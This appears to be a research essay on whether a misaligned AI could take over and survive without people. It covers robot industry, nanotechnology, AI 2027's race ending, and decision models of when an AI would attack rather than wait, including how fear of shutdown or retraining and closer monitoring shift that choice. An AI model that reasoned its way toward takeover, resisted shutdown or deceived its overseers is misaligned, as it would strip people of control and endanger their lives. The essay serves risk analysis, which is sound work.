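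Binder also assumes that a robot's AI needs about as much computing as a human brain, for which he uses an estimate of one petaflop, or a million billion calculations per second. On that basis, 20 million robots would need about five million GPUs, drawing eight gigawatts. Chipmakers already produce several million AI chips a year. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing span four orders of magnitude, and a requirement 100 times higher would mean more than 500 million GPUs and 800 gigawatts, well above the average electricity output of the United States. Binder agrees that a requirement 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

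### Permits and slow adoption

Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The delay matters much more for how long people would have after that AI arrived. A four-year delay would double the wait for 20 million robots, from four years to eight.

Reluctant investors would probably not delay robot-driven growth for very long. In a simplified version of Binder's model, investors put part of the economy's output into a separate robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 percent of GDP each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about 12 years, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than outside investment.

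Slow construction could have a larger effect. If half of output is invested, a one-year construction delay adds 3.2 years to the time electricity takes to double for the first time. If the effect stayed proportional, a three-year delay on every project would mean the first doubling took about 12 years. A three-year wait for a permit would probably cause less delay, because a company doesn't have to buy steel and machines until it has the permit, and it can apply for many permits at once.

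Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that regulation could stop it everywhere, partly because countries compete. Forethought's summary of an interview with him makes the stronger claim that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His calculation supports this for rules whose costs already appear in the 2017 data, but it doesn't cover what would happen if a government limited the number of new power plants.

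Permits would constrain an AI only while people could enforce them. After a takeover, the AI could ignore them, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and new equipment to arrive.

### Metals, power and chips

Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of US output, so it could become much more expensive without taking up much of the economy. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would have to mine ore with about 0.25 percent copper, which takes twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. At ten times the present size, grades would approach the point where the energy needed to extract copper rises at least a hundredfold. Manufacturers could switch to aluminum for most electrical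 uses, but their motors would be somewhat larger.

Cheap oil would run out sooner, once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one. A reader objected that Binder's calculation included only four hours of battery storage, far too little for reliable solar power. Binder agreed that solar power would need more and that batteries could be expensive. But these limits apply mainly to later growth and would do little to delay the first five million robots.

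Advanced chips could be a problem earlier. Another reader thought the main bottleneck might be doubling production of the best chips every year, because the industry is complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could compensate for long waits by expanding production. He admitted that he had not investigated this in detail, and that grouping chips into a larger industry category might hide a shortage.

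The reader's worry seems justified. Binder's model assumes that the economy makes everything itself by US methods, but the most advanced lithography machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Even a small industry can delay everything that depends on it. Robots could use older chips for some of their work, which would ease the shortage, but the AI systems controlling them would still compete for the best ones.

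### What economists doubt

Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated that it would add only about 1 percent to US GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth. That history is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace all human labor, since no earlier technology did. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did replace it, because people still had to operate the earlier machines.

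*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive and considers explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor. But it warns against high confidence, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. Vasco Grilo makes a related criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because a maximum growth rate describes how fast an economy could grow if its owners put growth first.

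One of Binder's readers questioned whether there would be enough demand, since companies produce things because somebody wants them, and asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another answered that governments in an arms race could want almost unlimited amounts of equipment, and that automated factories could keep building more factories without any customers. The second possibility is more relevant to takeover, because an AI that already controlled the factories could expand them for its own purposes. Without that control, it would need people to keep paying for more robots.

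## Nanotechnology and biological manufacturing as a way round industry

Even if the number of robots doubled every year, AI would still need people for several years. A very capable AI might avoid that wait by designing microscopic machines that made copies of themselves from common materials and then built whatever it needed. Ordinary robots could be enough for a takeover, as Turchin argues, but a growing robot industry would be much easier to notice than microscopic machines.

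Nobody has built such machines. People who debate them often treat three technologies as one: assembling hard materials atom by atom, using engineered living cells as factories, and combining the two.

### Yudkowsky's shortcut

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example of how an AI could use proteins to escape its need for human infrastructure. The AI designs the proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets someone to combine them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds stronger machines from diamond-like material. Those machines run on sunlight and make copies of themselves from elements in the air.

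This would work only if proteins could build with harder materials and the resulting machines could make all their own parts. To replace chip factories, the machines would also have to make computers that could run the AI, and the example includes little detail on how they would do this. Yudkowsky calls the example a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence might find something better.

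The idea of such factories comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that could build almost anything with atomic precision. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a method called mechanosynthesis, whereas ordinary chemistry mostly relies on molecules colliding at random. A desktop "nanofactory" would contain computers, conveyors and positioning arms of many sizes, and could build another nanofactory. Drexler expected it to produce a million times as much per kilogram as conventional machinery, because a part that moves only a millionth as far can repeat its movement a million times as often.

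### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1996, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their exchange of letters. Smalley had argued that a machine would need tiny fingers to control each atom, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, position molecules without fingers.

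Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they need water, and that biology can't make steel, copper, aluminum or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, and that its machinery would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction other than the intended one. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

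Neither had experiments that could settle this. Twelve years later, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when it might arrive.

### What happened to the diamond plan

In 2023, a computational physicist reviewed the most serious attempt to build Drexler's machines, a project that the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They chose to build with diamond because it is strong and stiff enough for tiny machinery. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, assemble complex structures, run many assembly lines in parallel and then build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

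Almost all their published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In four of five simulated attempts, the tool failed to let go and pulled the carbon away again. A later paper used more detailed simulations and reported that the carbon would stay in place every time. The tools could also react with each other, which would be a problem in a factory that used many of them. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because its surface is hard to image atom by atom. The reviewer guessed that at the current pace nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

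One reader objected that Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a hard test case, so failure with diamond is weak evidence about other materials. Others said that an AI could use engineered microbes instead, or that the review had assumed away the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky. Another reader answered that people who had repeatedly offered one mechanism should become at least slightly less confident when it looks infeasible. That seems right, because Yudkowsky's example was part of what made his general claim believable, although the claim could be true without it.

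### Atoms placed one pair at a time

Since that review, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has placed carbon atoms mechanically, using silicon instead of diamond. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both preprints that report the work.

The company scatters specially made molecules over a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. A microscope lowers a flat silicon chip until it touches one of these molecules. The carbon bonds to the chip and, if the attempt succeeds, stays there when the chip pulls away. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 327 of 351 attempts produced the intended structure. The researchers also attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms. Their largest pattern, an X, contained 18 carbon atoms.

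These results depended on preparing the chip. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a similar molecule with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the original's one germanium atom. This version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

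Smalley was too pessimistic about the basic chemistry, since these reactions are precise and take place in a vacuum without enzymes or water. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the work, says the experiments begin to answer the old question. His prediction about the list of reactions has held up better. So far the company has shown that it can remove hydrogen and silicon atoms and add pairs of carbon atoms.

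A machine that could copy itself is a very long way off. A cube of diamond one thousandth of a millimeter across, about the size of a bacterium, contains roughly 176 billion atoms. Placing them in pairs, at one pair a minute, would take about 170,000 years. At the million steps a second that Drexler thought possible, it would take about a day. To reach that speed, someone would have to build moving parts at this scale, reload the tools automatically and correct errors. At a 93 percent success rate for each pair, the chance of placing nine pairs without a mistake is only 52 percent.

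The method also relies on the industry it is supposed to replace. The carbon experiments took place at about −269°C, in a vacuum chamber, with silicon chips and molecules that people had made elsewhere.

### Living cells as factories

Living cells already copy themselves from common materials, as Drexler's machines are meant to do. Companies have used engineered bacteria to make insulin since around 1980, and engineered microbes now also make detergent enzymes, other medicines and ingredients for plastics. Developing them can be slow. Getting yeast to make an ingredient for the malaria drug artemisinin took about 150 person-years of work, by a common estimate.

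Biologists can also build a cell's entire genome, the DNA that carries its genes. In 2016, the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with just 473 genes. The team's first attempt to design a minimal genome from existing knowledge had failed, so it had to find out by experiment which genes the cell needed. The team didn't know what 149 of the 473 genes did.

Cells can't yet make most of what AI runs on. Some algae build intricate shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, but no known organism makes the pure silicon crystals that chips require. Engineered cells also tend to lose the abilities people give them. Making a useful product takes energy, so a mutant that stops making it can grow faster and displace the others. The cells grow in tanks that need sugar, pumps and clean water. Cells might therefore replace some chemical plants while leaving an AI dependent on farms, power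 stations and chip factories.

An AI could escape this only if it could run on something cells can make. Turchin says AI computations can't move into biological material. This seems too strong as a claim about what is physically possible, because cells make the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. But nobody knows how to grow tissue that could run an existing AI model. In 2022, researchers reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong a little better than chance. The neurons sat on a manufactured chip that sent them signals and read their responses.

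### Combining biology with harder machines

In his 2003 letters, Drexler expected engineers to reach a nanofactory in stages. They would first use self-assembling molecules to make simple machines in liquid. Those machines would give them limited control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines. Yudkowsky's example follows much the same path, with the advantage that it starts with proteins laboratories can already make.

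Some hybrid devices exist. In 2020, researchers used folded DNA to line up carbon nanotubes about ten nanometers apart, then made the nanotubes into transistors. They still needed conventional chipmaking equipment to add the electrical contacts. Nobody has shown the next step, a machine made of protein or DNA that builds a working machine out of a harder material.

The physicist who reviewed the diamond project doubted that this step would help. He couldn't see why a floppy biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope, or how it would stop two tools from sticking together. The working conditions also conflict, because proteins usually need water, while the exposed carbon in CBN's experiments survives because the vacuum contains almost nothing it can react with.

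A reader suggested a less ambitious hybrid, in which cells are redesigned to use materials that only factories can make today, such as carbon nanotubes. Such cells might not need diamond. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that strength has several meanings, and that a large diamond crystal withstands impacts less well than some materials made of protein.

### How fast living things multiply

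Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to follow robot factories as the last stage of an industrial explosion, and they use living things to estimate how fast it could grow. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Small organisms tend to multiply faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to animals with brains. The comparison with living things is one basis for their estimate that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

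A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so if one doubled every hour, its descendants would weigh a tonne after 60 hours. They would run out of food long before that. Organisms that live on sunlight are limited by light instead. If each square meter of a pond holds 100 grams of algae and gets enough sunlight for 20 grams of new growth a day, the algae would take five days to double, even if a single cell with plenty of light could divide in hours. They would then need a second pond to double again in the same time.

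These animals are also a poor guide to industry, because none of them makes chips or power plants. A rat makes only more rats, and to do so it needs food made by other organisms, including vitamins it can't produce itself. Space engineers' term "vitamin parts" comes from this dependence. Davidson and Hadshar recognize that their machines would have to do more than copy themselves. They suggest that the machines could have instincts for when to switch from copying to building more complex equipment, or could take instructions from an AI. Biology shows that fast copying is possible, but not how long it would take to build that equipment.

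### Whether design can replace experiment

All of this growth would begin only after someone had a design that worked. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI to need far less evidence than people do. He points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also mentions a theoretical limit, which is that a single yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the possibilities. To find the one working design among *N* equally likely candidates, an AI would therefore need at least this many results:

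log₂ *N*

For a million candidates, that is about 20. Real experiments would do much worse, because most designs fail without showing why, measurements contain errors, and the right design may not be among the candidates.

Go is also unusually easy to learn without experiments, since a computer can follow its rules exactly. The equations that govern molecules are too hard to solve exactly except in the simplest cases, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that an AI could wait for weeks. Errors in the simulation are a bigger problem than the time it takes. In Blue and colleagues' experiments, the bond that had to break and the bond that had to hold differed in calculated strength by less than 1 percent, so the outcome was hard to predict and they had to run the experiment to find out.

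Yudkowsky's best evidence is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could do this. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't work out. But AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over five decades. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable body of data, so an AI would have to create much of it.

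Recent work in biology suggests that AI can greatly reduce how many rounds of experiments are needed. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery used AI to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In a single round, it tested no more than 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half of the targets. Older methods usually require screening thousands or millions of candidates. People or machines still had to make and test every design.

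Whole genomes are harder to design. Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. The natural virus has about 5,400 letters of DNA, while the common gut bacterium *E. coli* has 4.6 million. A virus also can't copy itself without a living cell, so this was much easier than designing a self-sufficient organism.

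In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a more automated project. To lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose experiments for a robotic laboratory and used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the system had cut the cost by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures. The AI needed few rounds, but each included thousands of reactions, and it was improving a known process rather than inventing a new one.

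How long a new technology takes to develop depends on the number of rounds of experiments and the length of each. If a self-copying machine needed 100 rounds, one after another, the work would take about two years at a week per round and more than eight years at a month per round. Better predictions would reduce the number of rounds, and automation would shorten each one, though cells would still need time to grow and new instruments would still take time to build.

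In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about nanotechnology. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because systems far more intelligent than the best human experts might discover radically new technology quickly. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it might require a new approach that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built airplanes that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch.

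The recent results fit Cotra's view better for proteins, where AI has decades of measurements to learn from, and Lee's better for hard materials, where researchers are still placing atoms in pairs. Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and her version of this route would also need people at first. She imagines AI systems in a data center directing humans and robots in biological laboratories, so the AI would depend on those laboratories and the industry that supplies them during the research.

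## Acting early or waiting for robots

A misaligned AI that wanted to get rid of people would have to choose when to act. If it attacked while people still ran the power plants and chip factories, it might win and then break down. If it waited for robots, people would have more time to discover its aims and shut it down. In the best-known published takeover scenario, the AI waits for years. In a recent mathematical model, an AI with any reason to attack does so at once, but the model leaves out the AI's need for people.

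### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In the race ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival despite signs that its AI is misaligned. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-5, is advising most senior officials in the US government. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug."

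A footnote explains that Agent-5 expects to spread through space and would lose only a tiny share of what it could eventually reach by starting a few years later. But it could lose everything in a failed coup, because people still have the stronger armed forces, including nuclear weapons.

Agent-5 therefore gets people to build the machines that will replace them. It persuades American generals that China is developing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

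| Date in the story | What the AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Attempt a coup, though people could probably stop it | Nearly all physical work |
| End of 2028 | Produce a million robots a month | Build factories under its direction |
| Late 2029 | Open robot zones around the world | A few niche jobs, such as collecting old equipment for scrap |
| Mid-2030 | Kill almost everyone | Nothing it needs |

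In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them. By then everyone knows the successor could overpower humanity, but it waits because more power makes success more certain. In 2030 it builds around the remaining people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

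Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the story's AIs are "not in a rush" and first make sure that they could almost certainly survive on their own. He also says that many of the story's details are individually unlikely, and he recalls giving the AIs' particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

The story's rate of robot production leaves the AI a wide margin. Today's AI systems might need the work of 20 million people. If about five million robots working around the clock could replace those people, factories making a million robots a month would build enough in five months. The AI could have enough by mid-2029, but it waits another year. However, the story's robots probably include vehicles and machines fixed to a factory floor, so fewer of them could replace a maintenance technician.

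The speed of construction is harder to believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues have factories converting about five times as fast as car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. They argue that superintelligent AIs could make this possible by guiding every worker and tracking every delivery. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain starts by buying a tenth of America's car factories, which might make 100,000 robots a month. A million a month would match the output of the entire US car industry.

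Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took about three years from the start of construction in 1941 to reach roughly one bomber an hour, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half years. A fifth of those times is about seven months and eight months. Better management might remove many delays, but an advanced wafer spends about three months in a fab.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the speed the scenario had predicted. In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. If the whole scenario had run at that speed since April 2025, the killing would move from mid-2030 to between early 2031 and late 2032. But the grading used measures such as benchmark scores, computing and revenue, which are weak evidence of how quickly robots could build factories.

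### A model in which the AI never waits

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would seize control. In the model, the AI receives a reward of 1 for each time step it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the AI by *g*, which is less than 1, so a higher *g* means a more patient AI.

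If the AI never attacks, it can expect:

1 + *g*(1 − *p*) + *g*²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

If it attacks immediately, it pays a one-time cost *C* and misses the first reward, but it collects all the later ones without any risk of shutdown:

*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … − *C* = *g* / (1 − *g*) − *C*

With *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 and attacking is worth 99 − *C*. The AI should attack if doing so loses it less than about 49 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with *g* = 0.9, would give up at most about 3.7 steps of reward to attack, even with a 10 percent risk of shutdown at every step.

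An AI in this model either attacks at the first opportunity or never attacks. It gains nothing by waiting, because an attack always succeeds and the AI always loses the same amount by attacking, while each extra step brings another chance of shutdown. Saklakov notes that waiting could be worthwhile if it improved the AI's chances or reduced its losses from attacking. This applies to an AI that needs people, since its chance of surviving without them should rise as it gains robots.

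### Adding the need for people

A small extension shows what dependence does to the AI's choice. Suppose an attack always removes people, but the AI then survives without them only with probability *q*. Set the cost to zero, and count failure as worth nothing. An attack now is worth *q* × *g*/(1 − *g*). If the AI waits *n* steps while its chance of survival rises to *Q*, it can expect:

(1 − *x*^*n*) / (1 − *x*) + *x*^*n* × *Q* × *g* / (1 − *g*), where *x* = *g*(1 − *p*)

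The part before the plus sign is the reward the AI collects while waiting. The rest is the value of attacking later, reduced because people may shut the AI down first and because the reward comes later.

Suppose each step is a month, and *q* is 0.3 now and 0.9 after 50 months. In Binder's model, it takes about that long to build 20 million robots. The table also includes a case in which the robots are ready after 20 months.

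| Monthly risk of shutdown | Attack now | Never attack | Wait 50 months, then attack | Wait 20 months, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 38.0 |

If the AI's risk of being shut down is 1 percent a month, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 months, and waiting is its best choice. At 5 percent, that chance falls to 8 percent, so attacking now is better than waiting 50 months. The two options are equally good at about 3.4 percent a month, or roughly a one-in-three chance of shutdown each year. If the robots could be ready in 20 months, waiting would be best even at 5 percent.

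These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the AI's present chance of survival. Byrnes thinks a capable AI could rebuild from two robots and salvaged chips. If this gave it a 70 percent chance of survival today, attacking now would be worth 69.3, more than waiting 50 months even at the lower risk of shutdown. Heninger thinks missing skills would probably doom such an AI, which makes waiting look much better. Which of them is right therefore affects whether people would have years of warning, as well as whether the AI would outlive humanity.

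Waiting for robots also makes sense only for a patient AI. For an AI with *g* = 0.9 and a 1 percent monthly risk, attacking now is worth 2.7, while cooperating is worth 9.2 whether or not it plans to attack after 50 months. The AI barely values anything that far ahead, so it has no reason to wait for robots or, at these odds, to attack at all.

The extension covers only attacks that remove the workforce. An AI that took control and kept people working would not face the same risk of breaking down, but it would have to get them to obey.

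### How fear of shutdown can undo patience

For a misaligned AI, being retrained or replaced could be as bad as being shut down if the new system had different goals. AI companies replace their models often. An AI that expected to last about six months would face a monthly risk of about 17 percent, and never attacking would be worth only 5.7. It would gain by attacking if its overall chance of success were above about 6 percent. Short-lived models would therefore give up little by attacking, though the earliest ones would also be the least able to seize power or manage without people.

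Replacement is no threat to an AI whose successor shares its goals. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve it, which is one reason the two AIs can be patient. In the other ending, researchers stop Agent-4's copies from communicating freely and question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. An AI that foresaw this would have had a reason to act before the questioning began, whether or not it had robots.

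Waiting could also be dangerous because another misaligned AI might seize power first. The AI that waited could then lose its chance to achieve its goals, even if people never interfered with it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the American and Chinese AIs avoid this problem by reaching a secret agreement. Without one, each would have had a reason to act before it was ready.

Closer monitoring by people would have mixed effects. In the illustration, raising the monthly risk of shutdown from 1 to 3 percent cuts the AI's chance of lasting 50 months from 61 to 22 percent, and waiting is still its best choice. Raising the risk to 5 percent makes an immediate attack more attractive than waiting. That attack would be a catastrophe for people even if the AI then broke down, which would happen seven times in ten. But closer monitoring provokes an attack only if the AI notices the extra risk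 and can still act, so people who could shut it down without warning would not face this problem.

Saklakov also models the standoff as a game. People either trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If both sides know each other's incentives, peace can be stable only when fighting would leave the AI worse off. If people expected the AI to gain from fighting, they would shut it down, and an AI that expected to be shut down would fight.

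Dependence makes peace harder to sustain than this game suggests. An AI might lose by fighting today but gain by fighting in four years. People who looked ahead would then have a reason to shut it down now, while doing so was still fairly safe. An AI that expected this would have less reason to wait. Trusting the AI would make sense mainly if people expected to learn enough about its goals, or to change them, before the robots were ready.

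### The odds an AI would need

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a broader framework for deciding when an AI would seek to take over. The AI must be able to make and carry out complex plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help. Whether it then tries depends on five things:

- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it values what it would get by succeeding;
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it;
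- how strongly it objects to the steps involved, such as lying or killing;
- how good its best peaceful alternative is.

Leaving aside its objections to the steps, a simple formula captures the others. If success is worth *S* to the AI, failure *F* and its best alternative *B*, an attack pays only when the probability of success is greater than:

(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

In the illustration, a successful attack is worth 99 to the AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If the risk of shutdown is 1 percent a month, the best alternative to attacking now is waiting 50 months, which is worth 64.5, so the AI would need a 65 percent chance of success to justify attacking now. If failure were as bad as losing 50 months of reward, it would need about 75 percent. If failure were again worth nothing but the monthly risk were 5 percent, a 20 percent chance would be enough.

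An AI's takeover succeeds only if the AI survives afterward. An AI with an 80 percent chance of defeating people and a 30 percent chance of then running without them has only a 24 percent chance of doing both. It should wait if the risk of being shut down in the meantime is low, and attack if that risk is high.

Carlsmith mainly objects that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an AI that could take over very easily, in many different ways. For such an AI, even a slight benefit from takeover might be enough to motivate an attempt. When success is less certain, the AI's other motives matter more, and even imperfect training against deception or violence might prevent an attempt. Dependence on people is one reason success could stay uncertain even for an AI that was already very good at hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith thinks these earlier, weaker systems matter because people might use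 them to make later ones safer.

### What each side could threaten

If an AI killed the operators it relied on, it would lose electrical power whether or not anyone had planned to retaliate. This deterrent is more credible than most threats, which a frightened government might abandon, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But it deters an AI only from killing the workforce, and it weakens with each job that robots take over.

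To stop an AI from seizing control while people were still alive, they would have to withhold something deliberately. Their options differ in how soon the AI would feel the effect and how much people would suffer:

| What people could withhold | When the AI would feel it | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| Power for one data center | At once, if crews also disconnected its batteries and generators | The services it provides |
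| Power for a whole region | Within a few days, as backup fuel ran out | Water, heating and hospital care |
| Repairs and spare parts | Within weeks for some equipment, years for other equipment | Small at first |
| New chips | After years, if it only needs to keep running | Lost sales and slower computing |

An AI could survive the loss of one data center by keeping copies elsewhere. Cutting power to a whole region would be harder to survive, but people might not go through with it because it would hurt them too. Refusing to supply new chips would hurt them much less, so that threat is more believable, but the AI would have years to look for another source.

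People may also become unwilling to cut off an AI while they still can. In the race ending of AI 2027, senior officials rely on Agent-5 so heavily that losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend. The United States and China also can't easily stop using AI, because whichever country stopped would fall behind. People and the AI still depend on each other at this stage, but people's dependence is growing while the AI's is shrinking.

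The AI could make threats of its own, such as blackouts or an engineered disease. A blackout would also stop its data centers unless they had a separate power supply, so the threat would be more credible from an AI with its own solar panels. The AI might ask for something short of surrender, such as a robot factory, and giving it one could seem much better than a disaster. Each concession would leave people with less to withhold the next time.

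An agreement to share the future peacefully would be hard to enforce. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, by Alexey Potapov of the SingularityNET Foundation, points out that people may be unable to promise continued cooperation if they later feel threatened. The AI may also be unable to prove that it won't exploit a chance to take over. Countries face a similar problem when one is rapidly gaining strength, because the weaker side won't be able to hold it to its promises later. Potapov suggests limiting the AI in stages, and using continued access to critical supplies as an incentive for it to respect the limits. That could work only while people controlled supplies that the AI couldn't make itself.

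### Leaving Earth instead of fighting

Potapov mainly argues that an AI could avoid both obedience and conflict by cooperating with people while it builds an industry in space and gradually moves beyond their control. He uses Mars as an example because it has carbon, water ice and common metals. Machines would not need air or mild temperatures, and at first they could import the parts hardest to make.

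He applies this to Saklakov's model without doing new calculations. Early on, a war would harm the AI more than the model assumes, because it would cut off supplies from Earth. Cooperation would also benefit the AI more, by giving it access to Earth's factories. As more of its industry moved into space, the risk of shutdown would fall toward zero. An AI that planned far ahead might therefore never reach a point where attacking people was its best choice.

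Potapov suggests that such an industry might take between several decades and a century to build, which would leave a long time in which the AI could be shut down. At a shutdown risk of 1 percent a month, an AI would have less than a 3 percent chance of lasting 30 years. At 0.1 percent a month, it would have about a 70 percent chance. The plan therefore suits an AI that people already trust, one they would struggle to shut down, or one that could reduce the risk early in the move.

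An AI would probably also be able to replace human workers on Earth before it could do without Earth. If it could run a whole industry on Mars, it could probably run one on Earth, which already has factories, roads and refined metals, and where repairs don't depend on a spacecraft. It would then have to decide what to do about people while it still wanted Earth's resources. The AI in the race ending also wants to expand into space, and it kills people because they are in the way of the factories it needs to get there.

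Potapov accepts that independence would not make an AI benevolent, and that its later treatment of people would depend on its goals. His argument gives a plausible reason for an AI to cooperate early on, but much less reason to expect that cooperation to last once the AI has its own industry.

### Whether trade would protect people

Even an AI whose robots could do every job might gain from trading with people. The economic principle behind this idea is comparative advantage, which means that two parties can benefit from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, explains it with two imaginary countries:

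| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia is more productive at both jobs.

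People and robots could benefit in the same way while robots were scarce. Suppose a robot is slightly better than a person at cleaning solar panels and far better at assembling machines. An AI with too few robots for both jobs would gain by leaving the cleaning to people. It would therefore lose some production if it killed everyone as soon as it became self-sufficient. This would give it a reason to wait longer, but the benefit of waiting would shrink as it built more robots.

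Yudkowsky replies that the theory of comparative advantage only compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides continue to exist. It doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking what they live on. Europeans often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. The theory didn't guarantee horses work after cars arrived, because their labor could be worth less than their hay. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960.

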